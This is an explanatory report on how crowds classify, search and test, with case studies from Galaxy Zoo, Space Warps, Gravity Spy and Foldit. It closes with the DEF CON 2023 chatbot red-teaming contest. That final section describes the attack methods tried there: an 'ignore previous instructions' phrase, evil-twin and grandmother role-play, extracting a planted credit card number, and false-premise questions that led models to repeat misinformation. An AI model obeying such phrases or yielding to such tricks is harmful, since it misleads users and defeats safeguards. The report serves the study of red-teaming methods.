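Galaxy Zoo, which began in July 2007, asked volunteers to sort photographs of galaxies by shape, mainly into spirals, which have arms, and ellipticals, which look smooth. Each galaxy received about 39 votes on average, according to Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) in *Galaxy Zoo*.

When a spiral galaxy is small, faint or far away, its arms may not show up in the picture, and volunteers then call it elliptical. Astronomers call this *classification bias*. *Galaxy Zoo 1* (2010) points out that volunteers make this mistake with a high degree of agreement, so disagreement can't serve as a warning as it did in the Serengeti. The cause is the quality of the pictures, so experts would have the same problem with the same pictures. Collecting more votes doesn't help, and neither does giving more weight to volunteers who often agree with the others.

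Astronomers corrected the bias using information from outside the vote. They compared distant galaxies with nearby ones of similar size and brightness, then adjusted the distant galaxies' vote shares to match. This works only if such galaxies have not changed much over time, because light from distant galaxies shows them as they were long ago. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), a more recent release covering over 41,000 galaxies, left the votes uncorrected, partly because of this assumption.

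Organizers can sometimes detect a shared bias without knowing the right answers. Among spirals with clear votes, Galaxy Zoo's volunteers classified 18,471 as anticlockwise and 17,100 as clockwise. Land and colleagues then showed volunteers mirror images of a sample of galaxies. A real difference would have reversed, but the volunteers still chose anticlockwise more often. Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding bias*, traced the excess to galaxies whose arms were hard to see. People rarely disagreed about the direction, but when it was unclear whether a galaxy had arms, those who saw them leaned toward anticlockwise. Organizers of a chatbot test could run a similar check by swapping the positions of two replies and seeing whether raters still favor the one on the left.

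### What an organizer needs before taking a vote

Voting works only when everyone chooses from the same fixed set of answers. A panel can vote on whether a chatbot's reply contains somebody's home address. It can't combine the attacks its members write, because each attack is different, but it can vote afterward on whether each attack worked. People can also vote on which of two replies they prefer, though that measures their taste.

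The right answer must also be more popular than any wrong one for each kind of item, not just on average. An organizer can check this by having experts answer a few hundred items, including plenty of hard ones, and comparing their answers with the volunteers' vote.

Combining answers works only if people's errors are at least partly independent. Hiding other people's answers until everyone has voted helps, as does recruiting people with different backgrounds. Neither will help if the item misleads everyone, as when a chatbot's reply leaves out a fact whose absence only a specialist would notice.

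Several people also have to look at each item, which multiplies the work. Snapshot Serengeti needed about nine answers per image set, including the empty sets. Starting with five answers and asking for more only when people disagree would take less work. In Swanson and colleagues' analysis, the combined answer was right for at least 97 percent of the pictures with low disagreement after five answers. For a public event that produced 10,000 chatbot conversations, even this plan would require 50,000 answers before anyone looked again at the disputed conversations.

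## Training volunteers and keeping them: Zooniverse projects

An organizer needs fewer answers per item if skilled volunteers give them and the organizer knows who those volunteers are. Both take time, because volunteers have to practice and the organizer has to see enough of their work. Two projects on Zooniverse, the platform that also hosts Snapshot Serengeti, built practice and measurement of skill into the work itself. *Gravity Spy* (Zevin, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) reports that Zooniverse has reached over 2.5 million people in more than four hundred projects. The platform's records also show that few of those people stay long enough to use what they learn.

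### Planted pictures in Space Warps

When a massive galaxy lies in front of a more distant one, its gravity bends the distant galaxy's light and can produce several distorted images of it. Astronomers call the galaxy in front a *gravitational lens*. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes a search through about 430,000 small pictures from a sky survey, which were expected to contain roughly 90 lenses. About 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications in eight months. They clicked on anything that looked like a lens, or moved on to the next picture.

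Most people have never seen a gravitational lens, and lenses are so rare that a volunteer would look at thousands of pictures before finding one. So the researchers planted gold questions. Some were survey pictures with a simulated lens added. The others were blanks, which experts had checked and found to contain no lens. At first, 40 percent of the pictures were planted. The share fell to about 30 percent for a volunteer's second twenty pictures and 20 percent for the third twenty, then stayed at 10 percent to keep people alert. Volunteers knew that some pictures were planted but couldn't tell which until they had answered, when a message told them whether they were right. They got credit for a simulated lens only if they clicked on the lens itself.

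Beginners who are shown a simulated lens in every fifth or sixth picture may start to report lenses that aren't there. To discourage this, the website displayed how often simulated lenses were appearing, and its messages repeated that real ones are rare. Anyone who plants known failures among chatbot replies would need to give testers a similar warning.

### Updating the odds after each answer

Software also used the planted pictures to track the share of simulated lenses each volunteer had marked and the share of blanks they had correctly passed over. Both figures started at 50 percent, the score expected from random guessing, so newcomers' first answers had almost no effect.

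Each answer then changed the probability that a picture contained a lens, according to Bayes' theorem. If a volunteer marks a lens, the new probability is

P(lens | marked) = P(marked | lens) × P(lens) / [P(marked | lens) × P(lens) + P(marked | no lens) × P(no lens)].

Before anyone had looked at a picture, the researchers set P(lens) at 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000. Suppose a volunteer marks 80 percent of the simulated lenses and passes over 90 percent of the blanks, which means a false alarm on the other 10 percent. When this volunteer marks a lens in a new picture, the probability becomes

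(0.8 × 0.0002) / (0.8 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.9998) = 0.0016.

The picture is now eight times as likely to contain a lens, but the probability has risen only from 0.02 percent to 0.16 percent, because empty pictures are so common that false alarms on them far outnumber correct sightings. The next volunteer's answer updates this new probability. If five equally good volunteers in a row, including the first, marked a lens, the probability would reach 87 percent, and a sixth would bring it to 98 percent.

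The software counted a picture as a candidate once its probability passed 95 percent, and removed it from the site if the probability fell below one in ten million. A picture typically needed about ten answers to reach either limit. The calculation treated people's mistakes as independent, although volunteers could read one another's comments on a picture before answering.

### What the search found and missed

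*Completeness* is the share of all lenses that a search finds, and *purity* is the share of its candidates that really are lenses. In the first stage, the volunteers found 94 percent of the simulated lenses, with an estimated purity of 15 percent. About 2,000 volunteers then went through the candidates again. The planted pictures were harder this time, with fainter simulated lenses and blanks that had fooled people in the first stage. Marshall and colleagues expected the final sample to be over 90 percent complete and 30 percent pure. At the best cut-off, the second-stage volunteers found just under 90 percent of the simulated lenses with no false alarms, though the test included only 201 blanks.

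Marshall and colleagues call these figures upper limits because they left out simulated lenses that were hard to see. They also excluded lookalikes, such as merging galaxies and spiral arms, from the first set of blanks. The number of candidates suggests that these choices inflated the purity figure. A search that found 94 percent of 90 lenses with 15 percent purity would produce about 560 candidates, but the first stage produced 3,381. Unless the survey contained far more lenses than expected, the true purity at that stage was closer to 3 percent. Gold questions measure accuracy only on items that resemble them. If an organizer tested raters on blatant chatbot failures and harmless replies, their scores would be a poor measure of how well they judge borderline ones.

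Weighting the volunteers by skill made a large difference. With individual weights, Marshall and colleagues' analysis found about 90 percent of the simulated lenses. When they repeated it as if every volunteer were right 75 percent of the time, it always found fewer than 80 percent in the first stage and fewer than 60 percent in the second. In Snapshot Serengeti, weighting gained only about two percentage points, perhaps because a plain vote already did so well there.

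In a random sample of the remaining missed lenses, around 60 percent seemed to have gone, by chance, mainly to inexperienced volunteers, whose answers carried too little weight to raise the estimated probability that the picture contained a lens. Marshall and colleagues suggest sending promising pictures to the most skilled volunteers.

The project is weaker evidence that feedback improves volunteers' skill. Volunteers who classified more pictures had higher skill scores, but everyone's score started at zero and could rise only as they answered planted pictures, so part of the increase came from the software collecting more data on them. All the volunteers were trained, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

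### Levels of difficulty in Gravity Spy

Gravity Spy has run such a comparison. Its volunteers work on data from LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. Short bursts of noise called *glitches* can hide or mimic these signals, and LIGO records about one glitch per minute of observation. Volunteers see each glitch as a colored plot and sort it by shape into classes such as "whistle" and "koi fish."

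Beginners choose between two classes and "none of the above." In the early version of the project, the second level had six options, the third ten and the fourth twenty. A machine-learning classifier sorts the glitches first, and beginners receive the ones it classifies with the highest confidence. These are likely to be clear examples, and the beginners' answers also serve as a check on the classifier.

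Volunteers move up by answering gold questions that experts have labeled. The researchers had planned to test them instead on unlabeled glitches that the machine had classified with high confidence, so that volunteers wouldn't waste effort on glitches whose class was already known. Zevin and colleagues explain that this worked poorly because some of the machine's high-confidence classifications were wrong.

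Jackson, Østerlund and colleagues tested the levels on people who joined in late 2016 (*Teaching Citizen Scientists to Categorize Glitches using Machine Learning Guided Training*, 2019). The website randomly assigned them either to start at the first level or to see all the options at once after a longer tutorial.

| Result | Started at the first level | All options at once |
|---|---|---|
| Made at least one classification | 90% of 246 people | 71% of 140 people |
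| Average number of classifications | 228 | 121 |
| Average number of sessions | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy on gold questions, all levels | 90% | 54% |
| Accuracy on gold questions, full set of options | 56% | 46% |

The large gap in overall accuracy is misleading because people at the lower levels had easier questions. Random guessing would be right a third of the time with three options and 5 percent of the time with twenty. With the full set of options, the gap shrinks to 10 points, and the higher figure comes from only 15 people. Those 15 had earned three promotions to reach the fourth level, as only 30 of the 222 active volunteers in their group did, so they were probably more able or more determined than average to begin with. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that levels make people more accurate.

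The experiment better supports the claim that levels encourage people to take part, because that comparison includes everyone in both groups who got past the tutorial. The website didn't record people who left during the tutorial, and Jackson and colleagues believe the longer version drove more of them away. If so, those who stayed in the group with the longer tutorial were keener, and the true benefit of the levels may be larger than measured. The experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer options from that of seeing clearer examples.

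Many volunteers may have needed little training. Crowston, Østerlund and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Tracing to Model Learning in Online Citizen Science Projects*, fitted a statistical model of learning to the Gravity Spy answers of people who had made more than ten classifications. They estimated an 83 percent chance that a volunteer could already recognize a class when they first saw it. The estimate is uncertain because early knowledge is hard to distinguish from lucky guesses with this kind of model.

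Nearly 13,000 people had taken part by the end of 2018. About half reached the second level, and fewer than one in a hundred completed the last. Completing the last level took more than 3,000 classifications on average, largely because volunteers had to see enough examples of twelve new classes. The team later split the level in two.

### What nine weeks of training did for birdwatchers

A project with a small, committed group can ask for more preparation. Farr, Ngo and Olsen (2023), in *Evaluating Data Quality and Changes in Species Identification*, studied volunteers who survey birds around Salt Lake City. The volunteers took nine weeks of online lessons and quizzes and went out with staff at least four times. In a test of bird songs and calls, 49 of them identified 43 percent before the course and 73 percent afterward. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and the volunteers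 may have practiced on their own, but a gain of 30 points in about two months is large.

Volunteers could lead surveys if they identified at least 80 percent of the birds in the final test and passed a check in the field. Farr and colleagues compared 283 of their surveys with 283 that professionals did at the same places. Both groups measured their distance to the birds with a laser rangefinder, and their averages were almost identical. Volunteers counted about 28 birds per survey and professionals about 24.5, but the difference was not significant by the study's strict standard. Volunteers identified fewer species, averaging 10 per survey compared with 11.4 for professionals.

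So the training made volunteers better at recognizing birds by ear, but it didn't close the gap with professionals in naming species. It's unclear whether volunteers also got better at counting or measuring distance, because nobody tested those skills before the course. Much of the gap in species came from birds that volunteers noticed but couldn't name. They wrote "unknown bird" or a similar entry 366 times, compared with 130 times for the professionals. Such an entry does less harm than a wrong name, because an analyst can see what is missing. Snapshot Serengeti dropped its "I don't know" button because people overused it, but trained volunteers may use one more sensibly.

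### Who comes back

A nine-week course makes sense only for people who will stay for the season, and most Zooniverse volunteers don't return to a project for a second day. *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) followed 100,386 participants in the seven projects Zooniverse launched in 2010, over each project's first 180 days. On average, 73 percent of a project's participants contributed on only one day, and together they did 15 percent of the work. The most active tenth did 79 percent, with a range from 71 to 88 percent across the projects.

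The share of one-day visitors is slightly too high, because people who joined near the end of the 180 days had little time to return. Other measures also show a heavy dependence on regulars. *Finding Volunteers' Engagement Profiles in Human Computation for Citizen Science Projects* (2015) reports that volunteers it classes as persistent contributed 46 percent of the time spent on Galaxy Zoo and 40 percent of the time spent on another astronomy project.

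Contribution was even more concentrated in the first stage of Space Warps, where 1 percent of the volunteers, or 375 people, made 90 percent of it. Marshall and colleagues measured contribution as the number of pictures each person classified, weighted by skill. Skill was spread more widely, and a few thousand volunteers could have contributed as much as the top 375 if they had classified more pictures. The top 375 differed mostly in the time they gave. A prize contest for attacking AI models may depend on a similarly small group, even if thousands of people sign up.

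Effort also fell over time. The seven projects received the most work soon after launch, when Zooniverse announced them to its existing members. Activity then declined, apart from jumps after publicity such as an article in *Time* magazine. People who joined in the first week made up 22 percent of all participants and gave 33 percent of the hours. New people kept joining, but their work didn't make up for the loss of early volunteers. Even among people active on at least seven days, the average gap between visits grew from about five days at the start to eight days by the seventh visit.

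The total was still valuable. Sauermann and Franzoni counted 129,540 hours of unpaid work, which would have cost about $1.55 million at $12 an hour, the typical wage for student research assistants at American universities. That figure excludes the cost of building the website, recruiting people and answering their questions. They conclude that crowds suit work that can wait, such as going through an archive, better than continuous monitoring. An organizer who wants volunteers to check an AI model for new faults every week would have to keep recruiting.

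### What keeps people, and which people

Organizers can influence how long people stay, but the measured effects are modest. Gravity Spy's levels raised the average number of sessions from 2.0 to 2.5. According to *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data through detector characterization* (2021), the project's volunteers like to work on their own but value feedback from experts. Giving that feedback takes up the expert time that volunteers are supposed to save.

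Keeping more volunteers can also conflict with getting better work. In a field experiment reported in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, Lyons and Zhang (2019) gave volunteers clearer information about either the purpose of a task or the work it required. Both kinds of information reduced the number of contributions but improved their quality. Lyons and Zhang suggest that the information helped people judge whether the task suited them. *Scientists@Home* (Nov, Arazy and Anderson, 2014), a study of three projects, found that people who enjoyed the task for its own sake contributed more, but their contributions were no better. People who were committed to the project's goals or wanted to build a reputation contributed both more and better work.

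Whether training is worth the time depends on how long people stay. In Space Warps, 40 percent of the pictures were planted (eight of twenty) for a volunteer who left after twenty, compared with about 11 percent for one who looked at a thousand. A long course at the start would have wasted even more time, since most people would have left before using it. Gravity Spy wastes less by having beginners practice mainly on real data, so even someone who stays ten minutes does some useful work.

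The people who stay also differ from those who leave, which makes training look more effective than it is. In Snapshot Serengeti, experienced volunteers were more accurate than newcomers, who were right 78.5 percent of the time. Volunteers may have improved with practice, but the same gap could appear even if nobody learned anything. Suppose half of the newcomers are right 90 percent of the time and the other half 67 percent, for an average of 78.5 percent. If the weaker half leaves, the average rises to 90 percent.

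Researchers have to follow the same people over time to separate the two explanations. Farr and colleagues did this by testing people before and after the course, and Sauermann and Franzoni did it by tracking volunteers' speed. The most active tenth of volunteers took 14 percent less time per item than the others, but they were typically no faster on their first day, so practice probably explains the difference. Neither study shows how much the people who dropped out would have improved. Turns at public red-teaming events, such as those at the DEF CON hacker conference, are short, so participants have to learn from feedback during the session.

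### Working alongside machine classifiers

In 2015, according to Marshall and colleagues, automated searches for gravitational lenses produced lists in which only 1 to 10 percent of the candidates were real, and people had to inspect every one. In Gravity Spy, the machine was already about as accurate as the volunteers. Crowston and colleagues found that the machine was right in 95 percent of the classifications they examined and the volunteers in 93 percent. For most glitches, however, a classification counted as right if it matched the volunteers' most common answer.

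When a machine makes a good first guess, each item needs fewer volunteers. Crowston and colleagues simulated a system that combined the machine's confidence with an estimate of each volunteer's skill. It settled 62 percent of the glitches with an average of 2.7 human answers each, while many Zooniverse projects collected as many as fifteen. But the machine's errors were not independent of the volunteers' errors. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 75 percent of the time. Crowston and colleagues also warn against using the machine's answers as feedback, because volunteers might learn its quirks and become unable to catch its mistakes.

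The volunteers' work has shifted toward glitches that the machine can't classify. Volunteers at the highest levels look for groups of similar glitches that fit no known class and propose new classes to LIGO's scientists. Zevin and colleagues judge the results comparable to those of experts. These volunteers have had a lot of practice, and they have a search tool that finds similar images and scientists who evaluate their proposals. The project has also begun to give volunteers data from other sensors around the detectors so they can look for the causes of glitches.

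Image classifiers have improved since these studies, and by late 2026 routine sorting probably needs even fewer people. Keeping some people on it is still useful, because beginners learn on the easy images and also catch errors there. Jackson and colleagues report that when new kinds of glitch appeared in the data, the classifier sometimes assigned them to an old class with high confidence, and that even new volunteers could correct it. An automated judge of chatbot replies could make the same mistake with a new kind of failure, and nobody would notice if people saw only the replies the judge had marked as doubtful.

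## Open-ended search by volunteers: Foldit

Players of Foldit, an online game about proteins, come up with their own answers instead of choosing from a list, as do Gravity Spy volunteers who propose new classes of glitch. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Players look for that shape by bending and twisting a model of the chain on screen, and there are more possibilities than anyone could list. People who try to make a chatbot fail face a similarly open-ended task.

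Foldit, a game released in 2008, grew out of Rosetta@home, a program that folded proteins on volunteers' idle computers and displayed the process as a screensaver. Koepnick and Haydon (2019), in *Protein design by citizen scientists*, recall that by 2006 some volunteers were asking for something more hands-on. The biochemist David Baker, whose lab ran the project, says in *Protein designer David Baker* that people wrote in to say the computer was doing a poor job and they could do better.

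### Playing for low energy

Proteins tend to settle into the shape with the lowest energy. Rosetta, the software behind both projects, estimates the energy of any shape, and Foldit turns the estimate into a score, with more points for lower energy. Players can pull on the chain, hold parts together with "rubber bands" or freeze them in place. They can run automatic tools, such as "wiggle," which adjusts the shape to lower its energy. Practice levels teach these moves. A puzzle usually stays open for about a week, and players compete alone or in teams that share their models.

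Cooper, Khatib and Treuille (2010), in *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*, tested players on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. For each, they compared the best-scoring models from the players and from an automated Rosetta method that had the same starting point. The players' model was closer to the real structure for five proteins and about as close for three. Rosetta came closer on the other two, but its models were still basically wrong.

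In one of the players' clearest wins, the starting model had two neighboring strands swapped. It was 4.3 ångströms from the real structure on average (an ångström is roughly the width of a small atom). The players' best model was 1.4 ångströms away, and Rosetta's was 4.5. To fix this, a player had to unravel much of the protein, which temporarily made the score worse. Rosetta had tried some partial swaps but discarded them because their energy was too high.

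More than 57,000 players contributed to the research, and few of the top players worked in biochemistry. But the comparison was between the best of many players, who were using Rosetta's own tools, and one automated method, so it provides little evidence of how well a typical player would do. Players also had trouble when they had to start from a fully stretched chain instead of a partly correct model.

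### The monkey virus enzyme

The best-known Foldit result concerns an enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Researchers had crystals of the enzyme but had failed for over a decade to work out its structure. X-rays scattered by a crystal give only part of the information needed. Crystallographers can often get the rest from a model of a similar protein, but the model has to be fairly accurate, and none of the existing ones was accurate enough.

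Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues gave Foldit players three weeks to improve ten rough models from an earlier experiment, as reported in *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game players* (2011). The players produced over a million models, according to *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues, 2011). One team, the Contenders, produced a model accurate enough to solve the crystal structure. A player called spvincent greatly improved one part of the structure, grabhorn improved the core, and mimi produced the successful model by moving a misplaced loop into position.

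Scientists did the rest of the work. They made the protein, grew the crystals, collected the X-ray data and set up the puzzle. After the contest, they used a program to check the top-scoring models against the X-ray data. This check, which was separate from the game's score, identified the model that worked. Other software confirmed within hours that the solution was almost certainly right, and the scientists completed the final structure a few days later.

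The same paper reports weaker results from CASP9, a round of a contest in which research groups predict protein structures that are not yet public. When similar proteins with known structures were available, Foldit players did worse than the best methods. When none were available, players started from models that Rosetta had already optimized. Almost any large change lowered the score, so they mostly made tiny adjustments to wrong models. But for one protein, Rosetta had produced a nearly correct model and ranked it fourth out of five. A Foldit team picked that model and improved it into the best prediction any group made for the protein.

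Players have also beaten experts directly. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016) describes a contest to build a model of one protein from X-ray data. Once the organizers left out the parts of the protein with no fixed position, a team of Foldit players had the most accurate structure, ahead of trained crystallographers, undergraduates and automatic software.

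### One success is enough

Only 8 percent of players made the strand swap in the 2010 puzzle. If the players had voted on where the strands belonged, the wrong answer would have won easily. But a search needs only one person to find the right answer, and an easy way to recognize it.

Suppose each of n people independently has a probability q of succeeding. Each fails with probability 1 − q, so all of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

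P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A crowd can be good at a search even when nearly everyone in it fails. If each person has an 8 percent chance of success, 36 people are enough for a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If each person's chance is only 0.1 percent, 100 people have about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, and 2,000 people have about an 86 percent chance.

A value of 0.001 can mean that everyone has a one-in-a-thousand chance on each try, or that one person in a thousand can do the task and the rest can't. In both cases, if 2,000 randomly chosen people try once each, the chance of at least one success is 86 percent. If 100 people try twenty times each, the chance is still 86 percent in the first case but only about 10 percent in the second. When success depends on rare talent, recruiting more people helps more than asking the same people to keep trying.

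If the task needs knowledge that nobody in the crowd has, q is zero and adding people does not help. Ten thousand people who know no chemistry won't explain why one step in a chatbot's recipe for a drug would fail. Foldit avoids this problem by building biochemistry into the score and the tools. Koepnick and Haydon write that players don't need to know how molecules interact because the game already contains that information.

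The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. In CASP9, players who started from the same optimized models got stuck in the same places, and more players would have added little. Teamwork also makes attempts dependent, but in a way that helps. Suppose a solution takes three steps, and each person has a 1 percent chance of managing any one of them. A person working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of completing all three, so 1,000 people working separately have only a 0.1 percent chance. If they can recognize and share each completed step, the group is almost certain to finish. This requires a score that shows partial progress, which a tester doesn't get from a chatbot that refuses until an attack works.

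### When checking is expensive

Foldit later asked players to design small proteins that stick to a target, such as the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. The game's score can't establish whether a design will stick, so someone has to make the protein and test it. According to Foldit staff member bkoep in *Experiment results for MERS-CoV binders* (2021), even the best-looking designs have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of sticking.

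The lab tested 59 player designs against the virus that causes MERS, and none worked. Two earlier reports, *Experiment results for coronavirus spike binders* (2020) and *Experiment results for IL6R binders*, describe the same outcome for 99 designs against the COVID-19 virus and 100 against a human immune receptor. If each design had a one in a thousand chance of working, all 258 would fail 77 percent of the time, so these failures are poor evidence that the players designed worse proteins than professionals would have.

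The professionals tested far more designs. *Antiviral proteins block coronavirus infection in the lab* (Institute for Protein Design, 2020) reports that researchers at Baker's institute generated over two million candidates against the COVID-19 virus by computer and tested over 118,000 of them. Only about 100 showed any binding, by bkoep's account, but the best one, after further improvement, blocked infection in human cells. When q is the same for everyone, the group that can run the most checks has the best chance.

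The Foldit team made more designs by grafting parts of the 59 MERS designs onto other proteins and redesigning the originals with software. This gave 989 designs, none of which worked either. If the 989 designs had been independent and had the usual success rate, the chance of at least one hit would have been 63 percent. But most reused the same few dozen binding surfaces, and the target was unusually hard to bind. Only 11 of about 30,000 automated designs bound to it, all weakly.

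Experts can also filter the attempts before the expensive test. In *Drugit*, a version of Foldit for designing drug-like molecules, players suggested several thousand molecules. Software and an expert panel chose which ones to make, and the project confirmed that one bound to its target as the player had intended. That success required the panel's time as well as the players' work.

### Players who exploit the score

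An open-ended search produces whatever the score rewards. In *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (2019), Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues asked players to design proteins from scratch. Many of the first top-scoring designs were long, stretched-out spirals with no core. Rosetta calculated very low energies for them, but real chains like these would not fold into a single stable shape. After the researchers added rules that required a core, players began to design compact proteins. The researchers tested twelve of these in the lab, and six folded as intended.

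All the top designs were now bundles of spirals, because these scored best. The researchers limited the share of the protein that could be spiral, and players then produced more varied designs that looked just like those of experts. Only 4 of the 37 tested in the lab worked, because Rosetta underestimated the energy of certain strained shapes. Professionals had missed the error because they usually built their designs from pieces of natural proteins, where such shapes are rare. Koepnick and Haydon say that the team had no results to announce for two years, and that players then supplied the clue by noticing a discrepancy in the design tools.

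The researchers corrected the energy calculation, restricted the loops that players could use and added new design tools. After that, 46 of 97 designs worked. They made these changes at the same time, and players also had more practice by then, so the corrected calculation may not explain all of the improvement. But the episode shows that a high score can be badly misleading when nobody checks it against reality. The same risk applies when an automatic judge scores attacks on an AI model. The episode was also useful, because the correction is now standard in Rosetta. People who want a high score will try things that experts have no reason to try, and may expose errors in how the score is calculated.

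### How many players matter

Hundreds of thousands of people had played Foldit by 2020, according to HHMI, the medical research institute that helps fund Baker's work. But in 2021, most of Foldit's recent science puzzles had fewer than 100 active players at a time, as bkoep reports in *The AlphaFold prediction tool in Foldit* (2021). The number of people working on any one puzzle may therefore be closer to the second figure than the first.

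Among those who stay, success is fairly widely shared. The 56 working designs in the 2019 study came from 36 players, and the most successful player contributed to 10. The enzyme result depended much more on a few people, since three teammates made the main advances. Organizers can benefit from strong players without identifying them in advance, because they can use the score to find the best work, but they can't assume that a new crowd will include such players. Successful Foldit players have often had a lot of practice, so the game is better evidence about skilled amateurs than about first-time participants at a public event.

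Strong players can also share their methods. Khatib, Cooper and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*, studied "recipes," small programs that players write to automate their moves. In three and a half months, 721 players ran recipes more than 158,000 times. The most popular recipe, Blue Fuse, closely resembled a method that Baker's lab had developed independently but not yet published. Blue Fuse was more efficient than the lab's previous method, though the lab's new method outperformed Blue Fuse when it could use Rosetta's full tools. No recipe produced top models on its own, because players still had to decide when to use it.

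### After AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, performs Foldit's original task of predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 it far outperformed every other entrant in CASP. In CoSeC's *AlphaFold Revolution for Crystallographic Software* (2022), the software leader Eugene Krissinel calls AlphaFold's effect on programs for determining structures "significant, if not devastating." A lab with a puzzle like the monkey virus enzyme would now probably try an AI prediction before asking thousands of players.

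Foldit made AlphaFold available to players in 2021, partly as an easy way to check their designs. Of 148 designs already tested in the lab, 56 had worked. Rejecting every design with an AlphaFold confidence below 80 percent would have kept 50 of the 56 and raised the success rate from 38 percent to over 60 percent.

Players have also worked on repairing published structures. Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, gave them 58 poor-quality models. In 43 cases, automated cleanup produced a better overall structure when it started from the players' version instead of the published one. The fit to the experimental data showed no clear trend, improving significantly in four cases and worsening significantly in four. Some of the winning players used only scripts and automatic tools, so software could probably take over part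 of this work too.

Anthropic and the testing company Adaptyv invited anyone to design proteins with AI in a contest planned for the fall of 2026. They offered to test more than 5,000 designs in an automated lab, at a cost of over $1 million. They planned to select about 30 experienced teams and reserve up to about 15 lab tests per challenge for each.

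## Two public red-teaming events at DEF CON, 2023 and 2024

Foldit players usually had about a week for a puzzle, and they could see from the score whether a move had helped. In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas had only 50 minutes at a laptop to make a chatbot fail, and then a judge decided whether it had. When the organizers returned a year later, testers had to show that a model failed systematically, not just in a single answer. One of the most successful testers spent the whole weekend on it.

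### Fifty minutes with an anonymous chatbot

AI Village, the group behind DEF CON's AI program, organized the 2023 Generative Red Team Challenge with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* says that AI companies lost interest in providing access to their models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, because people were already posting its embarrassing failures online. The organizers canceled the event in January, then revived it with support from the White House. Participants tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

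Participants chose from a board of 21 challenges, and the website didn't show whose model they were using. The challenges included extracting a hidden credit card number, getting the model to describe a made-up mountain range as real, and getting it to cite a US law that doesn't exist. For most of the misinformation challenges, judges had to be able to check the facts on Wikipedia. This made grading easier but excluded errors that only a specialist would notice.

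Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, a set of slides with the organizers' first results, lists 2,244 people, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions over two and a half days. Judges accepted 2,702 of the submissions, or 42 percent. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45 percent, perhaps because the judges had not graded every submission. An article in ITPro Today mistakenly gives 2,702 as the total number of submissions.

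### What the success rates measure

The same article gives success rates from the organizers' full report, published in 2024. The table combines some of these rates with the conversation counts from the slides.

| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 1,668 | 76% |
| Geographic misinformation | 1,069 | 61% |
| Legal misinformation | 435 | 45% |
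| Overcorrection (treating a minority and a majority group inconsistently) | 191 | 40% |
| Calling one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

More than half of the submissions also succeeded in the challenges to extract the credit card number and to gain administrator rights on a fictional company's network.

Participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had won, so these percentages leave out most of the failures and are not attack success rates. Only 15 percent of all conversations led to an accepted submission. Even that figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer, because the participants were trying to get one. The figures also describe chatbots from 2023, and current models are far better at arithmetic.

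The rates depend on the judges as well as the models. Arithmetic errors are easy to judge, but judges disagreed about the challenge to make a model call some people less valuable than others. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a participant who got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions. Some judges thought the model had only praised the profession. Rumman Chowdhury, a judge and the head of Humane Intelligence, counted the answer as a model failure because people don't become doctors at random.

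The organizers had expected this problem. At a trial event at Howard University in July, they needed about one grader for every five participants to keep up. AI Village's recap describes several submissions that one grader lacked the cultural background to assess. It recommends that one person do the first sorting but more than one decide the final grade.

Long conversations also made it easier to persist with one idea than to look for new ones. The average conversation had about ten turns, and accepted ones had fewer than nine. AI Village suggests limiting the number of turns in the easier challenges. With a limit of one message per conversation, for example, someone sending twelve messages would have to try twelve different openings instead of repeating one idea in the same conversation.

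### What people learned about the models

It was already known by 2023 that chatbots make up facts and repeat stereotypes, but the contest added information about which approaches worked. Asking a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. If the trick had worked even 1 percent of the time, there would have been only about a 0.3 percent chance (0.99⁵⁸⁰) of 580 failures in a row. ITPro Today reports that chatbots also resisted most attempts at two other familiar tricks, asking them to play an evil twin or a kindly grandmother.

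Questions that contained a false claim worked much better. One participant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. In another conversation, a participant who claimed to be a historian with a PhD kept insisting that the First Amendment includes a "right to violence" until the model agreed.

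OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces part of the organizers' report, which says that people often tell chatbots what they believe, so someone with a mistaken belief may accidentally do what these participants did on purpose. The report also lists role-play and story-writing among the successful strategies. That is compatible with the failure of the evil twin, because companies can more easily train a model to recognize a well-known script than every possible story.

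It is doubtful that any of these findings were new. AI Village later concluded in *Generative Red Team 3* that its own 2023 contest did not uncover unknown flaws or yield insights into improving the models. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, had written for the White House that the event showed external red-teaming to be an effective way to identify new risks. But Mislove wrote about two weeks after the event, when the organizers were still analyzing the results. AI Village is more credible here because it had the full results and no obvious reason to understate them.

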